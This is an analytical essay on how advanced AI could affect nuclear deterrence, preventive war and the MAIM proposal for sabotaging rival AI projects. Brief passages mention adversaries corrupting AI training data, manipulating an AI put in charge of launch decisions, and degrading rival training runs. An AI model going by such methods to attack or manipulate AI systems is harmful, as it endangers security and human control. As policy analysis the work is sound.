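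Expert-level agents could nevertheless matter soonest in attacks on command networks, because a cyberattack needs no new fleet of satellites or drones. Nobody outside a few governments knows how well the real networks would withstand such an attack.

### Missile defence

A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch and destroy missiles that travel at up to 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help predict their paths and tell warheads from decoys. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. At that rate, three missiles would still get through, which would be a catastrophe if they carried nuclear warheads. Defending a whole continent against Russia would also be much harder. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range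 missiles, but not Russia's.

Pimpale's alternative is to keep tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit. Rivals could respond with more warheads and decoys, or with hypersonic missiles that change course. They could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the defender's AI training data. They have other ways to deliver a bomb, too. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists nuclear-powered cruise missiles among Russia's other projects for avoiding missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs.

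A shield of this size would take years to build, and rivals could watch it being built. That makes it a poor way to gain a sudden advantage, though it could still start an expensive arms race.

### Weapons that nobody has thought of

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "unknown unknowns", and Aschenbrenner wonders whether superintelligence could switch off all nuclear weapons remotely. No one can list countermeasures to unknown weapons. Fearon objects that if AI may have any ability that physics allows, every threat is possible and no policy makes sense. He prefers to ask what even superintelligence could not do, such as predict an attack's route if a general chose it by tossing a coin in private.

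Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat should not be discounted because it is hard to imagine. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to be cautious about superintelligence, but governments cannot use it to estimate the danger. It is also a weak argument when applied to expert-level agents, which would be about as clever as the specialists who already work on these problems.

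### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A disarming strike has to destroy almost all of a state's nuclear forces at once. Suppose a state has 200 nuclear targets, such as silos, launchers and submarines, and an attacker destroys each one with probability q. If the outcomes are independent, so that missing one target does not make missing another more likely, an average of 200 × (1 − q) targets survive, and the chance that none survives is q^200.

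| Success against each target | Average number of survivors | Chance of no survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.995% | 0.01 | 99% |

To have a 99% chance of destroying all 200 targets, an attacker must miss no more than about one target in 20,000. If the defender adds another 200 targets, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one has less than a 2% chance of destroying all 400.

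Missile defence could intercept some of the warheads launched by forces that survive a first strike, but those forces might include a submarine, which Winter-Levy says can carry as many as 200 warheads. If interceptors stopped 99% of 200 warheads, two would get through on average.

Assuming that strikes succeed or fail independently can be badly misleading. An average success rate of 99% could also mean a 99% chance that every strike works and a 1% chance that every strike fails, leaving the attacker to face the whole arsenal. The average number of survivors would still be two, but the chance of no survivors would rise from 13% to 99%.

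A shared failure in the defender's command system would have a similar effect. Suppose a cyberattack has a 90% chance of cutting off all 200 weapons, none of which can fire without orders. Even if each strike on a weapon has only a 99% chance of success, the chance of no immediate retaliation is now about 91%. A state would therefore want several separate ways to send an order, and using the same software in all of them would be a serious weakness.

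Shared failures can ruin the attacker's plan too. If there is a 5% chance that the attacker's targeting system has mistaken a whole class of decoys for real launchers, the chance of success can't exceed 95%, however accurate the missiles are. The attacker would also struggle to tell whether that chance was 5% or 50%. It can't rehearse against the real submarines and command networks, and a simulation includes only what its designers already know about them. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds for an operation that has thousands of uncertain steps and can't be tested realistically.

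### How much success would be enough

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons to overcome deterrence. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter, because the damage would still be devastating. Supporters of "damage limitation", long a part of American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also think that a state expected to lose only two could make more credible threats. In their view, an AI system that raised the chance of destroying each target from 90% to 99% would matter even though retaliation remained likely.

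A leader would also have to be willing to order a disarming strike. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked attack. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could weaken this restraint, because they could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. He estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people, instead of the tens of millions that planners once expected. That estimate assumes the strike succeeds, and a leader would also have to consider the millions who could die in retaliation if it failed.

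AI's effect on deterrence depends on speed as well as accuracy. Winter-Levy compares how fast a state turns AI progress into military advantage with how fast its rivals adapt. If the state moves faster, its rivals are vulnerable until they adapt. They would see satellites and interceptors coming years ahead, but might get no warning of software that extracts more from intelligence the attacker already collects. China's mobile launchers could lose some of their protection without China knowing. The attacker would still have to plan the operation and convince its own leaders, and China would still have its submarines.

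### Delegated and automatic launch

A state that fears an attack on its command system can let more people order a launch. Goldstein and Salib give the example of the American president, who has sole launch authority as far as the public knows. If AI-guided drones made assassination easy, the United States could extend that authority to lower-ranking officers, so that killing the president would no longer prevent retaliation.

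Delegating launch authority would make the state harder to disarm, but it would also create more ways for a war to start by mistake, because no one person could prevent a launch. If 20 commanders could each launch on their own, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly (these numbers are invented), the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 2% a year and 18% over a decade.

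Automatic launch replaces the commanders with a machine. Goldstein and Salib describe a system that would fire unless it regularly received a coded message telling it to wait. If the leadership died, the messages would stop and the missiles would launch. But a broken transmitter or enemy jamming would also trigger a launch. Rendall and colleagues think such systems might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind, and warn that an adversary could manipulate an AI put in charge of the decision.

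Governments have promised to keep people in control. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* records a 2024 joint statement to that effect by Presidents Biden and Xi, and a 2026 Russian report that human judgment plays a decisive role. But SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, points out that countries understand "human control" differently. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that there are no agreed definitions or ways to hold a state to its promise. A leader who switched on an automatic system during a crisis might claim to have kept control, even though no one would approve the launch itself.

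Other protective measures also raise the risk of accidents. Winter-Levy's examples are driving mobile launchers faster and cutting back on communications for fear that a rival will intercept them.

### Mistaken fear of disarmament

These dangers could arise even if AI never makes a disarming strike possible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress also influence how much risk states will take when they bring AI into nuclear forces. Pimpale, who thinks disarming strikes could become possible, expects states to expand their arsenals and shorten their decision times before anyone has built the necessary satellites and interceptors. Fearon, who thinks such strikes will remain impractical, still worries about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to fire. He considers such a crisis more likely than a planned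 attack by a leader who believes AI has made victory safe.

Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed that a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. This belief matters most when the state receives warning of an attack. A leader who trusts that the state's submarines will survive can wait to see whether the warning is false, because the state could still retaliate, but that reason to wait disappears if the leader thinks AI may have found them. Pimpale notes that a missile fired on a low path from a nearby submarine can travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, so the leader might have less time than that to decide.

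## Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes the other side is about to strike, as when a leader fires because enemy missiles seem about to leave their silos. The attacker thinks war is days or minutes away and wants the advantage of striking first. Preventive action is attack or sabotage meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A state that takes it may expect years of peace, but fears the terms it will have to accept as its rival grows.

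Israel has carried out both kinds of attack. In June 1967, after Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Israel justified the attack as pre-emptive, though historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. This attack was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was not about to attack Israel, but the Israeli government feared what Iraq might do years later with plutonium from the reactor.

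Governments tend to prefer the word "pre-emptive" because a state has a better legal case for striking just ahead of an imminent attack. Israel's defence minister used it for the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Writers on AI also often use it loosely, to mean preventive action. *The Manhattan Trap* discusses "preemptive" attacks on data centres to keep a rival from completing superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops the technology. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict* asks whether a leading power would launch a "pre-emptive strike" on a challenger close to AGI.

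The confusion matters because the two dangers need different remedies. Hotlines and reliable warning systems can reassure a state that fears an imminent attack, but they do much less for one that expects its rival to be far stronger in five years.

### When striking first pays

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated meetings do not make the promise credible, because a man who is shot in the back cannot punish the betrayal.

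Fearon turns this into a condition for war between states. Suppose state A wins with probability f if it attacks first and s if it is the one attacked, and war costs the two states a and b, measured as shares of whatever they are disputing. No peaceful division is stable if

f − s > a + b

Suppose fighting would cause each state losses worth 0.1 of the disputed good, whoever wins. If A wins 55% of the time by attacking and 45% by defending, the gap of 0.10 is less than the total losses of 0.20, and some divisions of the good will satisfy both states. If the figures are 70% and 40%, the gap of 0.30 is greater than the total losses. A would then need at least 0.6 of the good to refrain from attacking, and B would need at least 0.5. No division can satisfy both, because these shares add up to 1.1.

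Fearon doubts that leaders often face the extreme case. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually makes other disputes more dangerous because it leaves fewer settlements that both sides would keep. He also shows that technology can favour the attacker without creating this problem. If it only makes total victory and total defeat more likely than stalemate, states that care most about survival may become more cautious.

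Agents that search networks for flaws could widen the gap between f and s if the side that moves first can disable the other's communications. They could also narrow it if defenders repair the flaws in time.

### The commitment problem

Preventive war is puzzling because war destroys people and property, so both sides would be better off agreeing to roughly the outcome they expect from a war without fighting it. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states might fail to reach such an agreement.

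One is that states have private information and reasons to lie about it. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much more about the quality of its army than Russia did. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had announced this, and explaining how it planned to win might have lost Japan the war. A government with a new way into its rival's networks would be in much the same position, because the rival could close the hole once it saw the proof.

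The other reason is the commitment problem, the inability of a rising state to bind itself not to use its future strength. This can cause war even if both states know everything about each other. It works as follows:

1. Both states expect one of them to become stronger.
2. Once it is stronger, the rising state will be able to demand more, because its rival will accept worse terms to avoid a war it would probably lose.
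3. To keep the peace now, the rising state would have to compensate its rival for those future losses, which may be more than it can pay at once. It would have to promise the rest for later.
4. No authority can enforce that promise, and the rising state will gain by breaking it.
5. The declining state foresees this. If its expected losses are large enough compared with the cost of war, it attacks while its chances are still good.

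In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it never expects its rival to attack. The rising state need not be unusually aggressive, since almost any government will use extra bargaining power. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders feared would break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

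Powell (2006) argues that pre-emption is a version of the same problem. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power in the opponent's favour. He reduces several causes of war to the rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the two states together save by avoiding war.

### A worked example

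This example uses invented numbers to show the logic. Two states divide a good worth 1 in each period, such as the benefits of controlling a region, and the winner of a war gets all of it from then on. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, or next period with the lower probability p′. After that, the balance stays fixed. War reduces each side's payoff by c in every period from then on. The states value each period at δ times the one before, so with δ = 0.9 the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

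For the declining state, war now is worth

(p − c) / (1 − δ)

If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole good, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state makes the offers and leaves it only as much as it could get by fighting, which is p′ − c per period. (This assumes that p′ is at least c.) Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(p′ − c) / (1 − δ)

War now is worth more than this, and peace fails, when

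p − δp′ > (1 − δ)(1 + c)

With δ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.11. Suppose the declining state's current chance of winning, p, is 0.6. If that chance is about to fall to 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.33 and the state attacks. If it is about to fall only to 0.55, the left-hand side is 0.105 and the state accepts the peace.

| Chance of winning next period (p′) | Value of war now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
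|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 5.50 | peace |
| 0.55 | 5 | 5.05 | peace |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4.60 | war |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.80 | war |

The war is wasteful for both sides. When p′ is 0.3, fighting gives the declining state 5 and the rising state 3, out of a possible 10. A permanent division of 0.6 to 0.4 would give them 6 and 4. But both states know that after one period the rising state could cut its rival's share from 0.6 to 0.2 without provoking a war.

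Whether a declining state attacks depends on the speed of the change in power as well as its size. If its chance of winning a war fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in six equal steps, one per period, it would never attack, because the rising state could always compensate it for the next step. Both sides therefore have time to adjust their bargain during a slow weapons programme, but they might not if one side makes a sudden gain in cyber operations.

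A state may also attack to prevent a change that would never have happened. Suppose it thinks its chance of winning might stay at 0.6 or fall to 0.3. In this example, war becomes the better choice once the probability of the fall exceeds about 19%.

That threshold depends heavily on which state gains from avoiding war. The example gives the whole gain to the rising state after the first period. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps the gain. With the same numbers, a fall to 0.3 that was certain would still bring war, but an uncertain one would do so only if its probability exceeded about 85%. The logic of the commitment problem still holds, but neither threshold shows how confident a real government would have to be.

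Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) identify a deeper weakness in the theory, which explains why a state might start a war but not how fighting would solve the problem unless one side is destroyed. In the example, the winner takes everything for ever. A strike on data centres would leave the rival's researchers and much of their knowledge intact, so power might begin to shift again as soon as the rival rebuilt. An attack that delays the rival by two years is worth far less than the example assumes, unless the attacker can use that time to catch up.

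### When war costs more than it can win

The damage from a nuclear war would outweigh almost anything a state could gain. If c rises to 0.8 while p remains 0.6, war now is worth (0.6 − 0.8)/0.1, or −2, whereas giving up the whole good is worth 0. The declining state therefore does better not to fight, however far its chances are about to fall.

This conclusion fails if the state regards subjugation as worse than losing the good. Suppose it values life under a dominant rival at −0.5 per period and would have only a 10% chance of winning a later war. Fighting later would give it −0.7 per period, so it would submit. Even if it received the whole good in the first period, waiting would be worth only −3.5, so it would prefer war now, which is worth −2. If it valued subjugation at −0.2, waiting would be worth −0.8, and it would not attack.

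In this case, if the state thinks it will keep half the good in later periods unless its rival subjugates it, war becomes the better choice only when the probability of subjugation passes about 83%. A government facing nuclear retaliation would therefore need to be much surer of subjugation before it attacked than in the earlier example, although one that feared subjugation more would need less certainty.

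The argument about preventive war therefore depends heavily on the argument about decisive strategic advantage. Preventing a rival's AI lead might be worth a nuclear war if the lead seemed likely to remove the state's second-strike capability, but not if it merely improved the rival's bargaining position. But a government would have to judge which kind of lead it faced before the rival had the weapon.

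### What states did about nuclear programmes

States have faced this choice before, when a rival was building nuclear weapons. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. If the cost became too great, Eisenhower wrote, the United States would have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work, and was asking whether the country could afford it. According to The Metasophist, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured striking the Soviet Union first.

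The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Soviet leaders about acting against it, but they were not interested. American officials studied sabotage and air strikes. Some argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the military balance little, and that an attack might delay the programme by only a few years. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. The decision fits the model well, since officials who expected only a modest shift in power saw little reason for war.

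Israel judged the threat from Iraq very differently in 1981. It thought an Iraqi bomb could threaten its survival, it had a single building to destroy, and Iraq was already fighting Iran. The raid removed one route to a bomb, and Iraq did not retaliate. But the attack may have made Iraq more determined to find another route. Iraq then put much more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991.

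The strikes on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel began them on 13 June, attacking nuclear sites, missile forces, military commanders and scientists. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a smaller number at an American base in Qatar. Even afterwards, Israel and the United States could not be sure how much time they had gained. American officials' estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from months to about two years, and inspectors could not confirm what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. Israel had been willing to start a war, and the United States to join it, over a programme that had not yet produced a bomb.

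Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied such decisions in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They gathered the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically what distinguished them. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. An American government could see all three features in China, which the United States fought in Korea. This suggests that it could have a motive for an attack over AI. But the study counts plans as well as attacks, and the United States did not carry out its plans of the 1960s to attack China's nuclear facilities.

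Iraq, Iran and China before its first test could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's situation in 1969 was closer to that of today's AI powers, because China by then had a few nuclear weapons. That year the Soviet Union clashed with China on their border and asked how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but it did not attack. One case proves little, but there is no recorded example of a state bombing a well-armed nuclear power to stop it from developing a new technology.

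Two other cases show how much the decision to launch a preventive war depends on what a state believes about its rival and how fast power is shifting. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* classes the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive, and Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme. The same article warned that China's economic growth could lead to a preventive war with the United States. China's economy has since overtaken America's by purchasing power, and neither country has attacked the other. The shift took decades, and waiting never looked disastrous to American leaders in any single year.

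### Whether AI would be different

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), sets out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies them to three scenarios involving AGI. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

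The worked example suggests why that might be so. A state that already had AGI would know the technology worked, and might be able to use it to fight with smaller losses. A state trying to stop the first AGI would have to risk a war based on a forecast. However, the United States did not fight a preventive war to keep its nuclear monopoly. A state that expected AGI to let it disarm its rival would have more reason to act than the United States had then, but it would first have to trust that expectation.

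Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence on the rival's progress would also be too unreliable to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

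The lack of a clear threshold is a serious obstacle to preventive attack. Israel could time its decision to attack Osirak by the reactor's expected start, but an AI programme has many points at which an attack might be justified, and at each one a cautious leader can argue for waiting another month. By the time the evidence is clear, the rival may already be strong enough to resist. The same problem would affect mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal under which states would threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects.

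*The Manhattan Trap* argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as those who want the United States to race believe, then China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence. The United States could avoid the resulting risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required, and if rivals believe they can win, the United States cannot be sure of winning.

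They recognise that a full nuclear exchange would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. A rival might therefore choose a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or possibly small nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. Since the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war, its retaliation would not be certain. In the example, the attacker would be betting that c was nearer 0.1 than 0.8. A desperate government might take that bet, but the attack would also have to work, and one small enough to avoid a major war might leave most of the hundreds of targets standing.

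Rendall and colleagues also think the reasons for doubt might not hold. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war, and they think a state might do the same rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. The comparison supports their view that nuclear powers will sometimes take enormous risks. But Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and chose a naval blockade over an air strike. He could also make a specific demand, which the Soviet Union could meet by shipping the missiles home. It is much harder to say what evidence a government would have or what it would demand in an AI crisis, or how its rival could give up what its researchers had learned.

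Forecasts of the risk of attack differ widely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and his colleagues at the low end. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side assumes about AI. Burdette and Demelash consider how leaders would probably behave, while *The Manhattan Trap* examines what rational leaders should do if they knew that superintelligence would be decisive. Both could be right, since real leaders rarely have that knowledge.

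### What leaders would have to believe

A mistaken belief could be enough to provoke an attack, but Patell and Guest list three doubts that might hold a rival back. It might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The rival would face subjugation only if all three propositions were true. If it gave each a probability of 60%, assuming the earlier ones were true, the combined probability would be about 22%. To reach the 83% of the nuclear example, it would have to be about 94% sure of each.

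These doubts can shrink quickly, sometimes for bad reasons. A government may mistake a private company's project for a state programme, or a commercial announcement for a military advance. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These writers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power.

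IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American progress closely and that the United States will be unable to keep it secret, so China's beliefs about that progress should have some basis in fact. But the paper also reports that influential people in China appear more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts are wrong, China may see no reason to attack until the American lead is very large, which could mean a calmer few years followed by sudden alarm.

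Discussing RAND's work on preventive attack, Clark (2025) says in *Import AI 430* that the race for advanced AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Government advisers must then choose between explaining to policymakers how much AI might change the world and saying little in the hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledges that most people would call it crazy to keep policymakers uninformed, but does not think that settles the matter. Ignorance would be unreliable protection anyway, because leaders who first learned about powerful AI in a crisis would lack the time to consider alternatives to war that earlier warning would have given them.

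### Taiwan's chip plants

A conflict over AI could begin with a crisis over Taiwan rather than an attack on a data centre. Rendall and colleagues observe that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. They think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to such a war.

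Taiwan's chip plants are attractive targets for a state that wants to slow a rival's AI development. There are few of them, their locations are well known, and they supply data centres worldwide. The United States restricts the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, so a long interruption might hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. If Chinese leaders thought that AI was about to give the United States a decisive advantage, a blockade of Taiwan could look like a way to delay it without attacking American territory.

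Cutting off Taiwan's chip supply would be a poor way for China to stop an AI project that was close to success. Chips in data centres would keep working, and the United States already has a large stock of them. A cutoff would matter more over several years, but in that time companies could expand production elsewhere, including in Arizona. China would also have to risk war with the United States. Seizing the plants intact would be harder still, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. A deliberate attack on Taiwan for its chips therefore makes sense only if Chinese leaders expect AI to become decisive late enough for a shortage to matter, but before production has spread.

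Taiwan could make bargaining harder even if nobody planned such an attack. Powell examines disputes over things that are themselves sources of military power, such as the Golan Heights, where a concession weakens the state that makes it and so leads to further demands. Such disputes need not end in war if each concession changes the balance only a little, but they become dangerous when a single concession changes it a lot. In Powell's model, if war destroys a fifth of what the states are fighting over, war becomes certain only when a concession raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Powell thinks a river or mountain pass is unlikely to cause a jump that large.

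Control of Taiwan's chip industry might not amount to such a jump either, but a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power could believe it would. Compromise over the island would then be harder, because each side would suspect that a small change in Taiwan's status was a step towards control of the chip plants. Rendall and colleagues' warning is more convincing in this form than as a prediction that China would invade for chips. Beijing and Washington already have other reasons to fight over Taiwan, and believing that the future of AI was also at stake would make both less willing to back down.

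## Deterrence by sabotage of AI projects

A government that fears a rival's AI project could try to sabotage it without starting a war. It could corrupt the software or cut off a data centre's electricity, or let the rival know that it is able to. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats could keep great powers from racing each other to superintelligence. They called the resulting situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower knew that a nuclear attack would lead to its own destruction.

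### How the threat would work

Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and China is well behind. China loses whether or not American engineers keep control of it. If they do, the United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and if they don't, the AI might threaten everyone, including China. An American promise of restraint would not prevent loss of control, and China would still have reason to worry about American intentions if research made the AI more obedient.

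Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of responses. A state would begin by spying on the project, and might then secretly degrade its training runs, the long computations that produce a model. If the project continued, the state could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down. David Abecassis gives a more practical reason in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley: the attacker may not know which methods work until it has tried them.

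The proposal also includes measures to make the standoff more stable. States would:

- tell one another which kinds of AI project they would attack, and keep talking as the technology changes;
- build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people;
- avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance;
- let rivals check what large data centres are doing, so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services.

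The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent for leaving valuable assets exposed on purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left both open to retaliation. But the treaty helped preserve each side's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM would preserve each side's ability to strike first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that MAIM therefore reverses the logic of the Cold War, when the superpowers stayed at peace because a first strike was futile.

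In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that they meant the parallel with MAD only as a teaching aid. They compare MAIM instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran is an awkward example for a theory of deterrence, though, because the threat of attack did not persuade its government to give up the programme, and Israel and the United States eventually bombed it.

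### A prediction and a recommendation

The proposal claims that states will hold each other back through threats of sabotage, and that governments should encourage this. These claims need separate arguments. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the proposal's authors, makes both. It predicts that MAIM will become the default and urges the United States to prepare for it.

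Whether MAIM is likely is a separate question from whether it is desirable. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, suggests judging the recommendation by comparing three outcomes: a war that grows out of sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an unopposed American race to superintelligence. The comparison depends on how bad the war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China against one that the United States dominates.

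Some invented numbers show how these judgments interact. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of making superintelligence safe in a race and a 70% chance after a slowdown. Count a safe future as worth 1, and count war or unsafe AI as worth 0. If w is the chance that MAIM leads to war instead of a slowdown, MAIM is better than the race when

0.7 × (1 − w) > 0.5

This holds if w is below about 29%. Someone who values a future shared with China at only 0.8 would need w to be below about 11% to accept MAIM. So two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether to encourage MAIM.

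### Delaney's three premises

Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the state that might sabotage it, but the argument would also work with the roles reversed or with Russia in China's place.

Deterrence by sabotage assumes that China expects to be disempowered if the United States alone has superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or the country would cease to be a great power. An intelligence explosion could quickly widen a small American lead, which is the best reason to think China would believe this. The best reason to doubt it is that nuclear weapons might still protect China. Delaney thinks that dozens of Chinese warheads could survive an attempt to disable the arsenal, and that China would probably launch them. He gives the premise a probability of 70%.

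The premise that China acts requires Chinese attacks to delay American AI development by at least six months. China has a strong motive, because a dominant United States could break any promise it had made beforehand. But China would fear retaliation. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and an attack on AI infrastructure could look like an attack on the American economy or armed forces. China might also prefer to copy or steal the American models. Delaney puts the probability that the premise holds at 60%.

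**The United States gives way.** Americans probably care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, and China might agree to slow its own AI development in return. But the United States might think that it could continue in better-protected data centres, or that China is bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Delaney again estimates a 60% chance that the United States would give way.

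Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The result changes a great deal with fairly small changes in the inputs:

| | China expects disempowerment | China acts | United States gives way | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimates | 50% | 40% | 40% | 8% |
| Delaney's estimates | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Higher estimates | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% |

Lowering each estimate by 20 percentage points cuts the result by about two thirds, and raising each by 20 points more than doubles it. Delaney's estimates are personal judgments, and nobody has a record of similar cases to check them against. The 25% figure is therefore best read as a sign that he takes MAIM seriously but does not expect it.

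His estimates also imply a chance of about 17%, which he doesn't state, that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not give way. The chance that China believes it faces disempowerment and carries out damaging attacks is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the United States does not give way in two fifths of those cases. The 17% includes cases in which the United States quietly rebuilds and cases in which it fights, and in both, sabotage has failed to produce the restraint that MAIM is supposed to bring about.

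The calculation also leaves out the best case for MAIM, in which the United States never starts to race because it expects sabotage. Deterrence would have worked, but Delaney's second premise would count as false because China would not have attacked. He recognises that the United States might hold back for this reason, but his 25% does not clearly account for it.

### No clear line to cross

Deterrence is easier when both sides know what will provoke a response. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. The United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, without ever giving China an obvious moment to intervene.

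Hendrycks has suggested that the red line for sabotage could be a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI thinks this would leave too little time to respond, because automated research might lead quickly to a decisive weapon. Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, for example at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could monitor these activities more easily, but the world would have to give up some benefits of AI.

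Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival would have months or years to respond under most projections. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

A threat doesn't need an exact trigger. But American generals were vague about how the United States would respond to something everyone would notice, such as a national blackout. With AI, a government may not know whether the forbidden act has happened. For example, as OpenAI's agents came to finish more research tasks on their own during 2026, a rival would have struggled to say when to step in, or to prove its case to its allies.

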